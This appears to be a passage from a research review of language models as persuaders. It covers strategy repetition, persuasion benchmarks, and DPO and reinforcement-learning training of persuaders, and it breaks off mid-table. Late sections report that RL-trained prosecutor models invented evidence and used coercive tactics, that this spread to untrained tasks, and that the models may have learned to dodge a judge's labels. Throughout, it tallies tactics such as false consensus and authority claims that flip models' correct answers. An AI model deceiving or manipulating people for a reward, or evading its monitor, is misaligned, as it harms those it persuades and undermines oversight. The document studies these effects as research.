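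Instruction tuning does not necessarily reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and the data, the output can be more varied than the examples it was meant to match. Typicality bias therefore plausibly amplifies a persuader's habits, but those habits probably exist before preference training begins. If a model's mix of strategies were equally narrow before and after preference training, typicality bias would not be needed to explain the narrowness.

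Dalmiere and colleagues trained a persuader in three stages and measured how much it changed people's attitudes, not how varied its output was. They trained the model first on conspiracy pages, then on example arguments, and finally with a variant of DPO on pairs of arguments for the same claim, where the preferred argument was the one that had changed readers' opinions more. Then 835 people read texts on ten political issues from the model at one of these stages, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source. The average change in attitude was 0.103 after the conspiracy training, 0.178 after the training on arguments and 0.185 after the DPO stage.

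The last step, preference training, made no significant difference (0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.18 to 0.24). Both later stages used the same set of arguments, so the preference pairs may have had little to add. The result has some bearing on whether preference training makes persuaders stronger, but it can't show whether it makes them more repetitive, because the researchers did not count strategies. The preferred arguments were also the more effective ones, not the ones raters liked, so typicality bias had less opportunity to enter the training data.

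### No working picture of the listener

A persuader that can't tell what each listener knows and wants might send them all the same kind of argument. Psychologists call the ability to understand others through their beliefs and desires theory of mind. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) used a game called MindGames to test whether models can use this ability to persuade.

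The persuader's task is to get the listener to choose a particular one of three proposals, for example on AI policy. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety, speed of development and public trust, so there are nine facts in all. The listener is a simple program with fixed preferences, and it starts without four of the nine facts. It answers questions truthfully but volunteers nothing, and it always picks the proposal that best fits its preferences, given the facts it has. It switches to the persuader's proposal if it receives two particular missing facts, but chooses a different one if it receives all four. The persuader therefore has to find out which facts and preferences the listener has, and then decide what to leave out. Revealing facts at random works at most about 7.5% of the time.

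In one condition, the persuader could see the listener's knowledge and values from the start. In the other, it had to ask. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, later repeated the test with OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025:

| Persuader | Success when it had to ask | Success when it could see |
|---|---|---|
| People | 29% | 22% |
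| o1-preview | 10% or 18% | 78% |
| o3 | 6% | 65% |

The 2025 paper reports two gaps for o1-preview that imply different rates, but by the paper's own test the model did no better than chance. Both o1-preview and o3 did very well when they could see the listener's mental state and failed when they had to ask about it. In the harder condition, o3 revealed an average of 5.3 facts per game, compared with 2.5 for people, and asked fewer questions (4.7, compared with 6.1).

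The difference between the two conditions is causal evidence that a lack of information about the listener limits these models' success, but it doesn't establish that they lack theory of mind. Moore and colleagues note that the failures could also come from poor planning over several steps, limited memory or the program's unnatural silence. Newer models may do better.

The same habits worked well on people. When human listeners acted on their own opinions, o3 persuaded 43% of them without seeing their views and 94% after seeing them, compared with 37% and 54% for human persuaders. Only the difference after seeing the listeners' views was significant, and o3 played just 18 games in that condition. o3 revealed about as many facts per game when it could not see the listener's views (5.1) as when it could (4.9), and a persuader that succeeds by saying a lot to every listener has little need to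 adapt.

de Wynter and Yuan (2026), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, reached a similar conclusion from informal debates between people and models. The models changed the beliefs of participants and audiences, but they could not show that they understood how good an argument was or whether it had supporting premises. A persuader that can't judge its own arguments has no good basis for choosing between them.

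This explanation fits Poungpeth and colleagues' finding that models adapted their techniques more to the topic than to the user's replies. It fits the false-claim test less well, because the persuader received a claim and no information about the listener. Even a persuader skilled at understanding listeners could have adapted only to the claim. To test the explanation, an experimenter could first ask the persuader what each listener doubts. If it answered correctly and still sent every listener the same kind of argument, a failure to understand the listeners would not be the cause.

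### The pull of earlier turns

Everything the persuader writes in a dialogue becomes part of the context for its next message. Language models are good at continuing patterns in their context, including phrases that have already occurred, so each repeat can make another more likely.

Suppose a persuader has a 30% chance of appealing to authority in its first turn, and each appeal doubles the odds of another in the next turn. After one appeal, the chance of another is 46%. After two in a row it is 63%, and after three it is 77%. These numbers are invented, but experimenters have measured the same kind of growth in the chance of repeating exact wording.

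Researchers can test the cause directly because they choose what the context contains. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) copied a sentence into the context several times and measured how likely the model was to produce it again. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) extended this to models with up to 30 billion parameters. Even a string of random tokens, which started with a probability near zero, reached a probability near one after enough copies. The string has no meaning, so neither its quality nor its typicality can explain the increase.

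*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) found the effect in newer systems that listen and speak at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple" into conversations where it had not occurred and counted how often the model said it in the next 20 seconds. In both models they tested, more insertions led to more repeats. In natural conversations with one of them, the word that came to dominate was already becoming more frequent before the model got stuck.

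A model can also repeat itself because it has run out of reasons for a claim but still has to reply. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes earlier work in which models repeated themselves when they were uncertain, and smaller models did so more often. This may be why Han and colleagues noticed repeated arguments mainly in smaller persuaders.

These experiments all concern words and sentences, and we don't know whether earlier turns make a strategy more likely in the same way. Earlier text can also increase variety if the request calls for it. In *Verbalized Sampling*, jokes scored 57.6 out of 100 for variety when models were repeatedly asked for another joke in the same conversation, compared with 30.0 when the jokes came from separate conversations.

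A good test of whether a persuader's earlier turns cause it to repeat a strategy would be to replace them with messages that use a different one. The earlier turns would be the cause if the persuader continued with the new strategy, but not if it went back to its usual one. Deleting the earlier turns would be less informative, because a persuader without access to what it has said may repeat it by accident.

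Earlier turns can't explain the concentration that Ju and colleagues found, because their persuaders wrote only one message per claim.

### A test that gives no reason to vary

The design of the false-claim test may be enough to turn a mild preference into a strong habit. The persuader gets the same instruction for every claim, writes one message and never learns whether it worked. If it estimates that a reasoned argument works 40% of the time and an appeal to scarcity 38%, it should use the reasoned argument for all 1,919 claims, because mixing the two evenly would lower its expected success to 39%. Variety helps only if the persuader can tell which claims suit which strategy, and it can't learn that from the test.

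The persuader also can't know that it is repeating itself, because it writes each of the experiment's 1,919 messages without access to the others. When a model writes a list, it can see the earlier items and is less likely to repeat them, since a list of five identical jokes would be an unlikely piece of text.

Changing the request can make a model's answers much more varied. In *Verbalized Sampling*, the variety score for jokes rose from 30.0 to 58.8 when the researchers asked for five at once instead of one at a time. It rose to 62.5 when they also asked the model to give each joke a probability, the method the paper recommends. For poems, the three scores were 11.4, 18.3 and 21.9. Most of the gain therefore came from asking for several answers together. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that adding probabilities worked about as well as asking for all the answers without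 them, and sometimes worse.

Only the request changes between these comparisons, not the models, so the difference in output can be attributed to the request. The comparisons also show that the models can still produce alternatives after training, but tend to give their most common answer when asked for only one.

Raising the temperature, which makes the model choose words more randomly, is a weaker remedy. When Liu raised it from 0.3 to 1.5, a very high setting, the share of questions on which all ten answers were essentially the same fell only from 62% to 38%.

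If the design is the cause, a persuader should use more strategies once it can see its earlier messages and learn which failed. Feedback alone may not be enough, since the smaller persuaders in Han and colleagues' debates repeated themselves even though they could read the listener's objections. Training that rewards adaptation gives a persuader a stronger incentive to change strategy than the listener's replies do.

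### Matching the explanations to the two kinds of repetition

The most direct evidence is that earlier turns and the form of the request affect repetition, because when experimenters changed either one, the repetition changed too. Some of the evidence on training is also experimental, but it concerns metaphors and general answers rather than persuasive strategies.

| Explanation | Strategy concentration | Repetition within a dialogue | What experimenters changed, and what they measured |
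|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Possibly | Possibly | Reduced refusals; measured compliance and attitude change |
| Preference training | Yes | Yes, if one strategy is the likeliest at every turn | Training stages and examples; measured variety of answers |
| No picture of the listener | Across listeners, but hardly across claims | Yes, if the persuader ignores objections | What the persuader could see; measured success |
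| Earlier turns | No, if each message starts afresh | Yes | Repeats in the context; measured further repeats |
| Design of the test | Yes, if the model already has a favourite | No, if the listener replies | The form of the request; measured variety of answers |

The design of the test can't explain why Llama used a much narrower range of strategies than the other three models, because all four had the same task, knew equally little about the listener and had no earlier turns to copy. Unless GPT-4o's labels are misleading, the difference must come from the models themselves, most likely from their training. Olmo 3 would be a good model for testing this, because its developers have released the model as it stood after each stage of training. Researchers could have every version argue for the same false claims and see at which stage the strategies narrow. The base model would need a few example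 messages first, since it has not learned to follow instructions.

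## How success depends on the claim, the listener and the strategy

Relying on a few strategies makes a persuader less successful only if other strategies would have worked better on the same claims and the same listener. To test this, Ju and colleagues told each persuader to use a single named strategy for all 1,919 false claims, and repeated the test for each of eleven strategies.

### Eleven strategies on instruction

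The strategies come from research in psychology and communication. The table shows success rates, in percent, when each model played both persuader and listener. The last column averages GPT-4o's rates across four groups of topics, weighted by the number of claims in each.

| Strategy | What the persuader does | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Falcon-3-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Chooses for itself | 29.0 | 44.4 | 68.1 | 19.0 |
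| Fluency | Uses simple, rhythmic, memorable wording | 40.8 | 53.2 | 76.1 | 30.2 |
| Scarcity | Presents the information as rare or exclusive | 41.6 | 46.1 | 69.3 | 22.6 |
| Repetition | Restates the key point in different words | 26.0 | 55.3 | 73.1 | 23.0 |
| Framing | Stresses losses, feelings or morals | 35.8 | 39.8 | 73.1 | 22.6 |
| Argument quantity | Piles up many shallow arguments | 24.1 | 47.5 | 70.4 | 17.0 |
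| Authority | Poses as an expert and cites studies or institutions | 32.9 | 42.1 | 61.5 | 20.6 |
| Affective forecasting | Predicts regret for rejecting the claim, pride for accepting it | 25.9 | 43.0 | 68.9 | 18.9 |
| Argument quality | Reasons carefully from evidence | 31.5 | 41.1 | 64.6 | 16.7 |
| Conformity | Says that most people already agree | 20.8 | 43.0 | 71.1 | 11.3 |
| Information isolation | Tells the listener not to trust other sources | 13.2 | 44.2 | 58.6 | 13.2 |
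| Flattery | Praises the listener, then slips in the claim | 20.8 | 34.1 | 65.5 | 7.5 |

Telling a model which strategy to use sometimes made it much more persuasive. Fluency and scarcity each raised Llama's success rate by about 12 points, and repetition raised Qwen's by 11. But repetition lowered Llama's rate by 3 points, and flattery lowered the rate for all four models. Instructed strategies did better than the model's own choice in 21 of the 44 combinations of model and strategy, so a strategy chosen at random was about as likely to hurt as to help.

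The flattery instruction openly mentions false information, and the isolation instruction calls for control over what the listener sees. Safety-trained persuaders may have declined these instructions more often, which would partly explain why the two strategies scored low.

The instructions for fluency and repetition both suggest repeating the key message. Each repeat gives the listener another copy of a sentence to complete when it is asked the question. *Reasoning or Rambling?* provides some evidence that this works. The researchers replaced a persuader's reasoning with its conclusion, repeated only a few times and padded with filler to a fixed length of 362 tokens, and persuasion rose considerably. An earlier study found that a now-retired OpenAI model rated repeated statements as truer, but *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), which covers several models, reports that the effect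 of repetition varies between them.

### Separating the listener from the persuader

Self-play can't show why repetition worked for Qwen but not for Llama. Llama may be bad at writing repetitive messages, or it may be hard to persuade with them when it is the listener.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, shows that self-play, in which a model tries to persuade a copy of itself, can be a misleading test of persuasiveness. Nine listeners judged texts, for example on whether they were toxic, and a persuader then tried to change each verdict over ten turns. In self-play, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 performed about equally, changing 70% and 69% of their own verdicts. Against models from other companies, Claude changed 47% and GPT-5.4 changed 62%. Grok-4.1 Reasoning changed only 19% of its own verdicts but 36% of those from other companies' models.

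Giving several models the same messages is a better way to isolate the listener's effect. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) did this with six listeners and arguments written by GPT-4o. Over four turns, each listener read either a repeated false claim or a set of logical, credibility-based or emotional appeals. In further conditions, the researchers described the speaker as an authority, reworded the messages, or gave the listener a trait such as low self-esteem. The table shows how often, in percent, the listener switched from a right answer to a wrong one on factual yes/no questions.

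| Listener | Original messages | Speaker has authority | Polite rewording | Listener has low self-esteem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.0 | 17.5 | 20.4 | 35.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.7 | 68.4 | 57.6 | 58.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.7 | 95.0 | 76.5 | 96.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.1 | 72.6 | 78.3 | 88.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 42.1 | 49.6 | 39.8 | 38.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 39.3 | 44.2 | 39.2 | 41.8 |

Appeals to authority made Llama-3.3-70B easier to mislead by 14 points and Mistral-7B harder to mislead by 18. Both models received the same arguments, so the difference must come from the listeners. The choice of listener also mattered far more than the choice of condition. The six listeners differed by up to 80 points on the original messages, while no single listener varied by more than 22 points across the seven conditions. However, these conditions only modified existing messages, so strategies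 that produce entirely new arguments could have larger effects.

*Persuasion Propagation* (Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2026) found that success also depended on the listener in matters of opinion. A separate model wrote the arguments, and a change of position counted only if it lasted through eight unrelated questions. Authority worked best on GPT-4.1-nano, which changed its position 69% of the time, compared with 52% when the argument used no particular tactic. Evidence worked best on Mistral-Nemo-12B (46%, compared with 33%). Llama-3.1-8B changed its position 87% of the time without a tactic and less often with any of the five tactics tested.

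The listener's task matters too. Scarcity was Llama's best strategy for false facts, but it had little effect in *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), where three models recommended products. The researchers added marketing language to the description of an invented brand that had the same specifications as a well-known one. Claims of authority and customer testimonials overcame the known brand's advantage 50–73% of the time, compared with about 10–13% for scarcity, anchoring and warnings of loss. The strength of the wording also mattered. For one model, claims of authority worked 14% of the time when subtle, 55% when moderate and 9% when aggressive.

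Wei and colleagues kept the listener fixed and compared strategies across 8,800 dialogues. The persuader played a prosecutor in historical London criminal trials, and the listener played a juror who initially put the probability of conviction at 10%. Some cases had stronger evidence, and some persuaders and prompts worked better than others. To allow for this, the researchers removed the effects of the case, *g*, and of the persuader and prompt, *c*, before calculating a correlation for each strategy *k*:

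$$r_k = \mathrm{Corr}\big(x_{ik} - \alpha^{(k)}_{c(i)} - \beta^{(k)}_{g(i)},\;\; y_i - \alpha^{(y)}_{c(i)} - \beta^{(y)}_{g(i)}\big)$$

Here *x*ᵢₖ is 1 if dialogue *i* contains the strategy and 0 if it does not, and *y*ᵢ is the juror's final probability of conviction. Distorting the evidence, inventing evidence and pressing the juror to change its belief had some of the strongest positive correlations. Logical appeals and anchoring, which sets a reference point early, also correlated positively. These correlations do not prove that the strategies changed the juror's belief. For instance, a prosecutor might press harder because the juror is already wavering.

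### Four topics and a pair of examples

Ju and colleagues also asked whether the best strategy depends on the subject of the claim. They had GPT-4o sort the claims into four groups: people, geography, culture (including language and art) and everyday life (including technology and products). The people group was the largest, with 844 claims, and the everyday life group was the smallest, with 161.

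Persuasion success varied widely by topic. Without a set strategy, Llama persuaded itself of 35% of the false claims about people but only 11% of those about everyday life. Falcon did best on geography, at 76%. The leading strategy also changed with the topic for every model except GPT-4o, for which fluency came first in all four topics.

To illustrate this, the paper gives two examples in which GPT-4o was both persuader and listener:

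| False claim | Authority | Many arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The poet Eugen Roth worked in Paris (true answer: Munich) | Succeeded | Failed |
| The language of the Royal Society of British Artists is Thai (true answer: English) | Failed | Succeeded |

Ju and colleagues suggest that authority can undermine the listener's confidence in a fact about a real person, while many plausible arguments work better on general knowledge. GPT-4o's average results support only the first half. Authority beat argument quantity on claims about people (25.8% against 19.8%), but it also did slightly better on claims about culture (19.6% against 17.6%), the group that the Thai example fits best.

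In both pairs, the successful message stated the false claim more firmly, which is another possible explanation for its success. The successful message about Thai treats the change of language as already decided and lists its benefits, while the failed one refers to a "discussion" about the change and considers what it might mean. The successful message about Roth affirms that he worked in Paris, while the failed one soon turns to what the city "might have" or "could have" offered him. Two pairs aren't enough to show that either firmness or strategy caused the difference, and a second message written with the same strategy might have had the opposite result.

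### Does one strategy fit all?

Ju and colleagues conclude that no single strategy works best everywhere, which is true of the rankings. It doesn't follow that a persuader would gain much by changing its strategy from topic to topic. Let *w*ⱼ be the share of claims on topic *j*, and *s*ⱼₖ the success rate of strategy *k* on that topic. The possible gain is

$$\text{gain} = \sum_j w_j \max_k s_{jk} \;-\; \max_k \sum_j w_j s_{jk}$$

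The first term is the success rate when the best strategy is used for each topic, and the second is the rate when the best single strategy is used for all the claims. For Llama, scarcity is the best single strategy and also the best on every topic except people, where fluency succeeds on 46.7% of claims and scarcity on 45.3%. Claims about people make up about 45% of the test, so switching to fluency for them adds 0.45 × 1.4, or about 0.6 percentage points. The second row below shows the average success rate of the eleven strategies, and the last row shows the gain from choosing a strategy by topic for all four models.

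| How the persuader picks a strategy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Falcon-3-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own choice | 29.0 | 44.4 | 68.1 | 19.0 |
| At random from the eleven | 28.5 | 44.5 | 68.4 | 18.5 |
| Fluency for every claim | 40.8 | 53.2 | 76.1 | 30.2 |
| The model's best strategy for every claim | 41.6 | 55.3 | 76.1 | 30.2 |
| The best strategy for each topic | 42.3 | 56.1 | 76.7 | 30.2 |

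Matching the strategy to the topic gains less than one point for any model and nothing for GPT-4o. Even these gains are probably overestimates, because the same claims were used to choose the best strategies and to score them. Nearly all of Qwen's gain comes from about 15 extra successes on everyday-life claims, where information isolation happened to do well.

Fluency is the best strategy, or close to it, for all four models. Using it for every claim scores 0.8 points below the best strategy for Llama and 2.1 points below it for Qwen, and matches the best strategy for the other two.

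Four broad topics may be too crude a guide, though, and a persuader might gain more by choosing a strategy for each claim. Suppose that two strategies each succeed on 40 of 100 claims. Choosing the best strategy for each claim would succeed on 80 claims if the two sets of successes don't overlap, but on only 40 if they are identical. Ju and colleagues report how often each strategy worked but not how much the successes overlapped, so the possible gain is unknown.

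Choosing a strategy claim by claim helps a persuader only if the strategies rank differently on different claims, and then only on claims where some strategies would succeed and others would fail. If one strategy multiplied the odds of the false answer by 20 on every claim and another multiplied them by 10 (the factor *K* from the discussion of stored knowledge), the first would succeed wherever the second did, so a persuader should always use the first.

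Huang and colleagues' results suggest that many questions are vulnerable whatever the approach. Across their six listeners, they found 2,788 cases in which the listener was persuaded on a question under all seven conditions, and only 389 in which it was persuaded under exactly one. Of those 389, 264 involved a trait assigned to the listener, which a persuader normally can't control. The paper does not report how many cases involved two to six conditions. Its main text also states that no question was vulnerable in every setting, which seems to contradict the count of 2,788 unless it refers to a stricter test covering all four kinds of message.

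In *Jagged Judges*, different tactics flipped partly different items. Items that flipped after a counterargument often also flipped after an appeal to expert authority (a rank correlation of 0.69), but there was less overlap between mild doubt and a false claim of consensus (0.36). A persuader that knew which items were vulnerable to which tactic could therefore do somewhat better by choosing its tactic for each item.

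Listeners' initial certainty may predict whether persuasion succeeds better than the topic does. When more of the nine judging models in the Meta study agreed on an item before any pressure, persuaders were less likely to change a verdict on it. The correlation averaged about −0.59 and was negative in all 84 combinations of task and type of pressure. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* draws a related prediction from economic theory, that persuasion has the most influence when the listener's initial belief is neither very weak nor very strong. Topic may be a poor predictor because claims on the same topic can range from famous facts to obscure ones.

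### Does repetition cause low success?

Ju and colleagues write in their abstract that persuaders mostly use repetitive strategies, "leading to low success rates". Their own results do not support this explanation. If each model had used its single best strategy for all 1,919 claims, which is as repetitive as possible, it would have scored 8 to 13 points higher than it did with its own choices. Picking at random from all eleven strategies would have added much more variety but changed each model's score by no more than about half a point.

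The problem is therefore which strategies the models favour, not how often they use them. Qwen chose flattery most often when it was given no instruction, but flattery was its least successful strategy when it was told which one to use. Llama's most common choice, argument quality, did slightly better than its unguided messages but 10 points worse than scarcity. This comparison assumes that a strategy works about as well when a model chooses it as when the model is told to use it, which nobody has checked.

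Repeating one strategy on the same listener may work about as well as varying it. *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (Cai, 2026) gave a persuader eight attempts at each of 50 false claims derived from CounterFact. The listener remembered nothing from earlier attempts, while most versions of the persuader could learn from their failures. A persuader that kept to one strategy and refined its message succeeded at least once on 47 of the 50 claims. One that picked strategies at random, with no memory, succeeded on 48. The most elaborate version, which diagnosed each refusal and then either refined its message or changed its approach, succeeded on 45.

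The differences between these three persuaders are too small to rank them, and with eight attempts per claim, almost any approach may have worked. DeepSeek-Chat was the persuader, the listener and the judge, so the results have the usual problem of self-play. Some messages also changed the meaning of the question, such as one in which the persuader argued that certain scholarly classifications place Christian worship under Islam. Still, the experiment suggests that reusing a strategy does little to reduce its success when the listener can't remember it.

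*Jagged Judges* tested listeners that could remember the conversation. Over ten turns, the researchers either repeated one scripted tactic, cycled through four tactics in random order, or had another model write each challenge in response to the conversation so far. The strongest scripted tactic was a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed with the verdict. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that had changed by the tenth turn.

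| Approach over ten turns | Yes/no verdicts | Ratings from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the claim about reviewers | 43.5 | 39.6 |
| Cycle through four tactics | 37.1 | 23.7 |
| Adapt to the listener's replies | 54.5 | 44.5 |

Repeating a strong tactic worked better than mixing it with weaker ones, so variety again did not help in itself. But the three weaker tactics gained almost nothing from repetition after the second turn, and the claim about reviewers levelled off around the fourth. On the first turn, the adaptive persuader did no better than that claim, and much worse on the five-point ratings (10% against 22%), but it kept changing verdicts until the end. It also wrote new arguments at every turn, so some of its advantage may have come from the new content rather than a better choice of tactic.

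## Training persuaders to choose better strategies

Because the best strategy varied from claim to claim, Ju and colleagues tried to train persuaders to choose one. They used DPO, the preference training method that Tan and colleagues used to make listeners more careful. The preferred message was the one that had persuaded the listener of the false claim.

### Learning from pairs of messages

The training used the 3,000 CounterFact claims that the researchers had set aside for it, and had four steps:

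1. The persuader writes several messages for a false claim, following different strategies from the list of eleven or no set strategy.
2. The listener reads each message and answers the question.
3. The researchers draw five random pairs for the claim, each with one successful and one failed message.
4. DPO adjusts the persuader to make the successful message likelier relative to the failed one.

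For the Danube claim, a message citing the invented institute in Trieste might convince the listener while a flattering one fails, and the two would form a pair. A claim gave no pairs if all its messages succeeded or all failed, so the persuader learned only from claims where the choice of message made a difference. Two messages can also differ in length, firmness and wording, so the persuader did not learn about strategies alone.

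The standard DPO loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here *x* is the request, *y*⁺ the successful message and *y*⁻ the failed one. π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy made before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly a change in probability affects the loss. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the successful message by 4 and lowers that of the failed one by 6, the expression in brackets becomes 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1 and the loss falls to 0.31.

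Ju and colleagues print a shorter formula, which is equivalent to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log p_+ - \log p_-)\big)\big]$$

where *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the probabilities of the false answer under a successful and a failed strategy. It uses these instead of the probabilities of whole messages, and it has no reference model. It is probably shorthand for the standard loss, since a persuader has to learn to write messages, not to answer "Paris".

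Leaving out the reference model would matter if the researchers had really trained that way. A pair's influence on training is proportional to one minus the value of σ. With the reference model, every pair starts with the same influence. Without it, and with β at 0.1, this factor starts at 0.99 for a pair whose successful message has a log-probability 50 lower than the failed one, and at 0.007 for a pair with the opposite gap. Gaps this large are common between long paragraphs, so many pairs in which the persuader already favoured the successful message would barely affect training.

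### More variety, but little more success

After training, the persuaders again argued for the 1,919 test claims without a strategy instruction, and GPT-4o labelled their messages as before. The changes in success were small, and one was in the wrong direction:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Falcon-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate before training (%) | 29.0 | 44.4 | 68.1 |
| Success rate after training (%) | 30.2 | 40.8 | 69.6 |
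| Change (percentage points) | +1.25 | −3.60 | +1.56 |
| Effective number of strategies before | 1.9 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Effective number of strategies after | 2.1 | 6.6 | 7.3 |

Each success rate has a standard error of about 1 point, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The gains for Llama and Falcon are about that large, so they could be due to chance. Qwen's loss is slightly more than twice its standard error. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller because both tests used the same claims, but calculating it would require the results for each claim.

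All three models used a wider range of strategies after training, but Qwen, the only one whose success rate fell, broadened its range more than Llama did. The new mix of strategies would have added only about 0.3 points to the success rates of Llama and Qwen and 0.9 to Falcon's. This estimate assumes that each strategy worked as well as it did before training when the model was instructed to use it, and that messages labelled "No Strategy" or "Other" succeeded at the model's average rate. Qwen's messages must therefore have become less persuasive for some reason other than its choice of strategies.

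Falcon's broader range also comes partly from messages that GPT-4o couldn't classify. Its messages using flattery fell from 566 to 343, while those labeled "Other" rose from 72 to 207. Llama still relied on argument quality in 67.5% of its messages, down from 70.7%.

The paper's table of strategy counts contains misprints that make the changes look much larger than they are. It lists Llama's use of authority after training as 68.26%, but 131 of 1,919 messages is 6.83%. Llama's use of fluency is listed as 30.75% instead of 3.07% (59 messages). Two of Falcon's percentages are about ten times too low. Its 5 messages using repetition are listed as 0.03% instead of 0.26%, and its 4 using scarcity as 0.02% instead of 0.21%.

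Training had a larger effect when the persuaders received a strategy instruction. Success rose for all eleven strategies with Llama and for ten with Falcon, but for only four with Qwen. The largest gain was for Llama with flattery, from 20.8% to 33.5%. Ju and colleagues suggest that the trained model blended in the strengths of other strategies. It may also have learned to refuse less often, because a message that corrects the false claim will nearly always fail and become the rejected half of a training pair. Information isolation, the other strategy likely to prompt refusals, gained 7.7 points. But fewer refusals can explain only part of the improvement, because repetition and conformity each gained about 8 points and neither gives the model much reason to refuse.

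Untrained models told to use fluency still did 6 to 12 points better than trained models that chose their own strategies. The training did not damage general ability, since scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed.

These are self-play results, and Ju and colleagues don't specify whether the listener in the post-training tests was the original model or the trained one. If it was the trained model, the scores also reflect any change in how easily it yields. They did not test the trained persuaders on a different listener.

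### Learning from outcomes

The persuader wrote all the messages in the DPO pairs before training, and nobody checked whether its new messages worked as training changed how it wrote. In reinforcement learning, the persuader keeps writing new messages during training and receives a reward based on each result. Its parameters are then adjusted to make higher-reward messages more likely.

One common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the persuader try the same case several times and compares the attempts with one another. The advantage of attempt *i*, with reward *R*ᵢ, is

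$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

If four attempts earn 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7, the mean is 0.3 and the advantages are about −0.9, −0.4, −0.4 and 1.7. The program makes the messages in the last attempt more likely and those in the other three less likely. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the program learns nothing from the case.

The results can be far stronger than those of Ju and colleagues. Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues reported in *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (August 2026) that a single targeted argument from a persuader trained by reinforcement learning was enough to drive listeners' accuracy close to zero. A persuader could succeed this often by tailoring every argument or by repeating one kind of message that nearly always works on its listeners, so the high success rate alone is not evidence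 of adaptation. A persuader that had found such a message would have no reason to vary it.

What a persuader learns depends on what it is rewarded for. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to play prosecutors in historical London trials, with a reward based almost entirely on how much they raised the juror's probability of conviction. When the juror started at 10%, training increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points for the 4B model and from 37 to 86 for the 8B model, out of a possible 90.

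Much of the change in their behavior was towards manipulation. The prosecutors had to argue from a fixed list of evidence, so invented claims were easy to identify. They invented about one claim per trial before training and more than six after 100 training steps. Training against a juror who started at 50% had a weaker effect, and 73% of those dialogues contained some false information, compared with nearly all of the dialogues with the sceptical juror. The models also gave false information in tasks they weren't trained on, in which they persuaded a buyer to view a house or a patient to follow nutrition advice.

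Wei and colleagues had rewarded the models equally for honest and dishonest ways of raising the probability of conviction, without telling them to deceive. When they added a penalty for each of eleven misleading or coercive strategies, the use of these strategies fell by more than half, but persuasion improved by only about a quarter. Starting from examples of honest persuasion by GPT-5.4-mini gave a better compromise between honesty and persuasiveness. However, the same model played the juror, imposed the penalties and counted the strategies afterward, so the persuaders may partly have learned to avoid its labels.

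### Rewarding each turn

In a long conversation, a single reward at the end doesn't show which messages helped. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by measuring the listener's attitude after every turn. They built a set of simulated conversations called PersuArena and a training method called PROBE-RPO.

PersuArena has 120 test scenarios about subjects such as healthcare, money and work. A language model plays the listener and has a hidden profile with one of four reasons for resisting: a firm belief, a threat to its identity, a dislike of pressure, or mixed feelings. The listener can accept the request, accept on one condition, reject it, or end the conversation undecided. It is instructed to end the conversation if the persuader's last two turns offered nothing new, which penalizes repetition within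 a dialogue.

After each of the listener's replies, the researchers make a temporary copy of its context and ask the copy three yes/no questions. These ask whether the persuader has understood its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether it is more open to the request than before. The researchers read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and discard the copy, so the questions never enter the conversation. For question *k* after turn *t*,

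$$s_{t,k} = p^{\text{yes}}_{t,k} - p^{\text{no}}_{t,k}, \qquad B_t = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} s_{t,k}, \qquad r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}$$

The listener's attitude *B* runs from −1 to 1, and the reward *r* for a turn is half the change in *B* during that turn. The rewards for a whole conversation add up to half the difference between the final and initial attitudes, so the persuader can't earn more just by prolonging the conversation.

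In one scenario, a lab manager tries to get a senior scientist, who dislikes pressure, to replicate a result before submitting a paper. The first two turns, a question about the scientist's concerns and an appeal to credibility, scored 0.01 together. A concrete 30-day plan with no forms or committees scored 0.72, and leaving the terms to the scientist added 0.24. The final turn added 0.03, and the scientist agreed. The total was 1 because the scientist's attitude moved all the way from −1 to 1.

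Liu and colleagues combined these rewards with one for the final decision and one for strategy, scored by a judge model. They trained Qwen3-4B with all three and compared it with versions trained without some of them. The table shows the percentage of conversations that ended in each way.

| Persuader | Accepted | Accepted on a condition | Undecided | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.0 | 25.0 | 65.8 | 4.2 |
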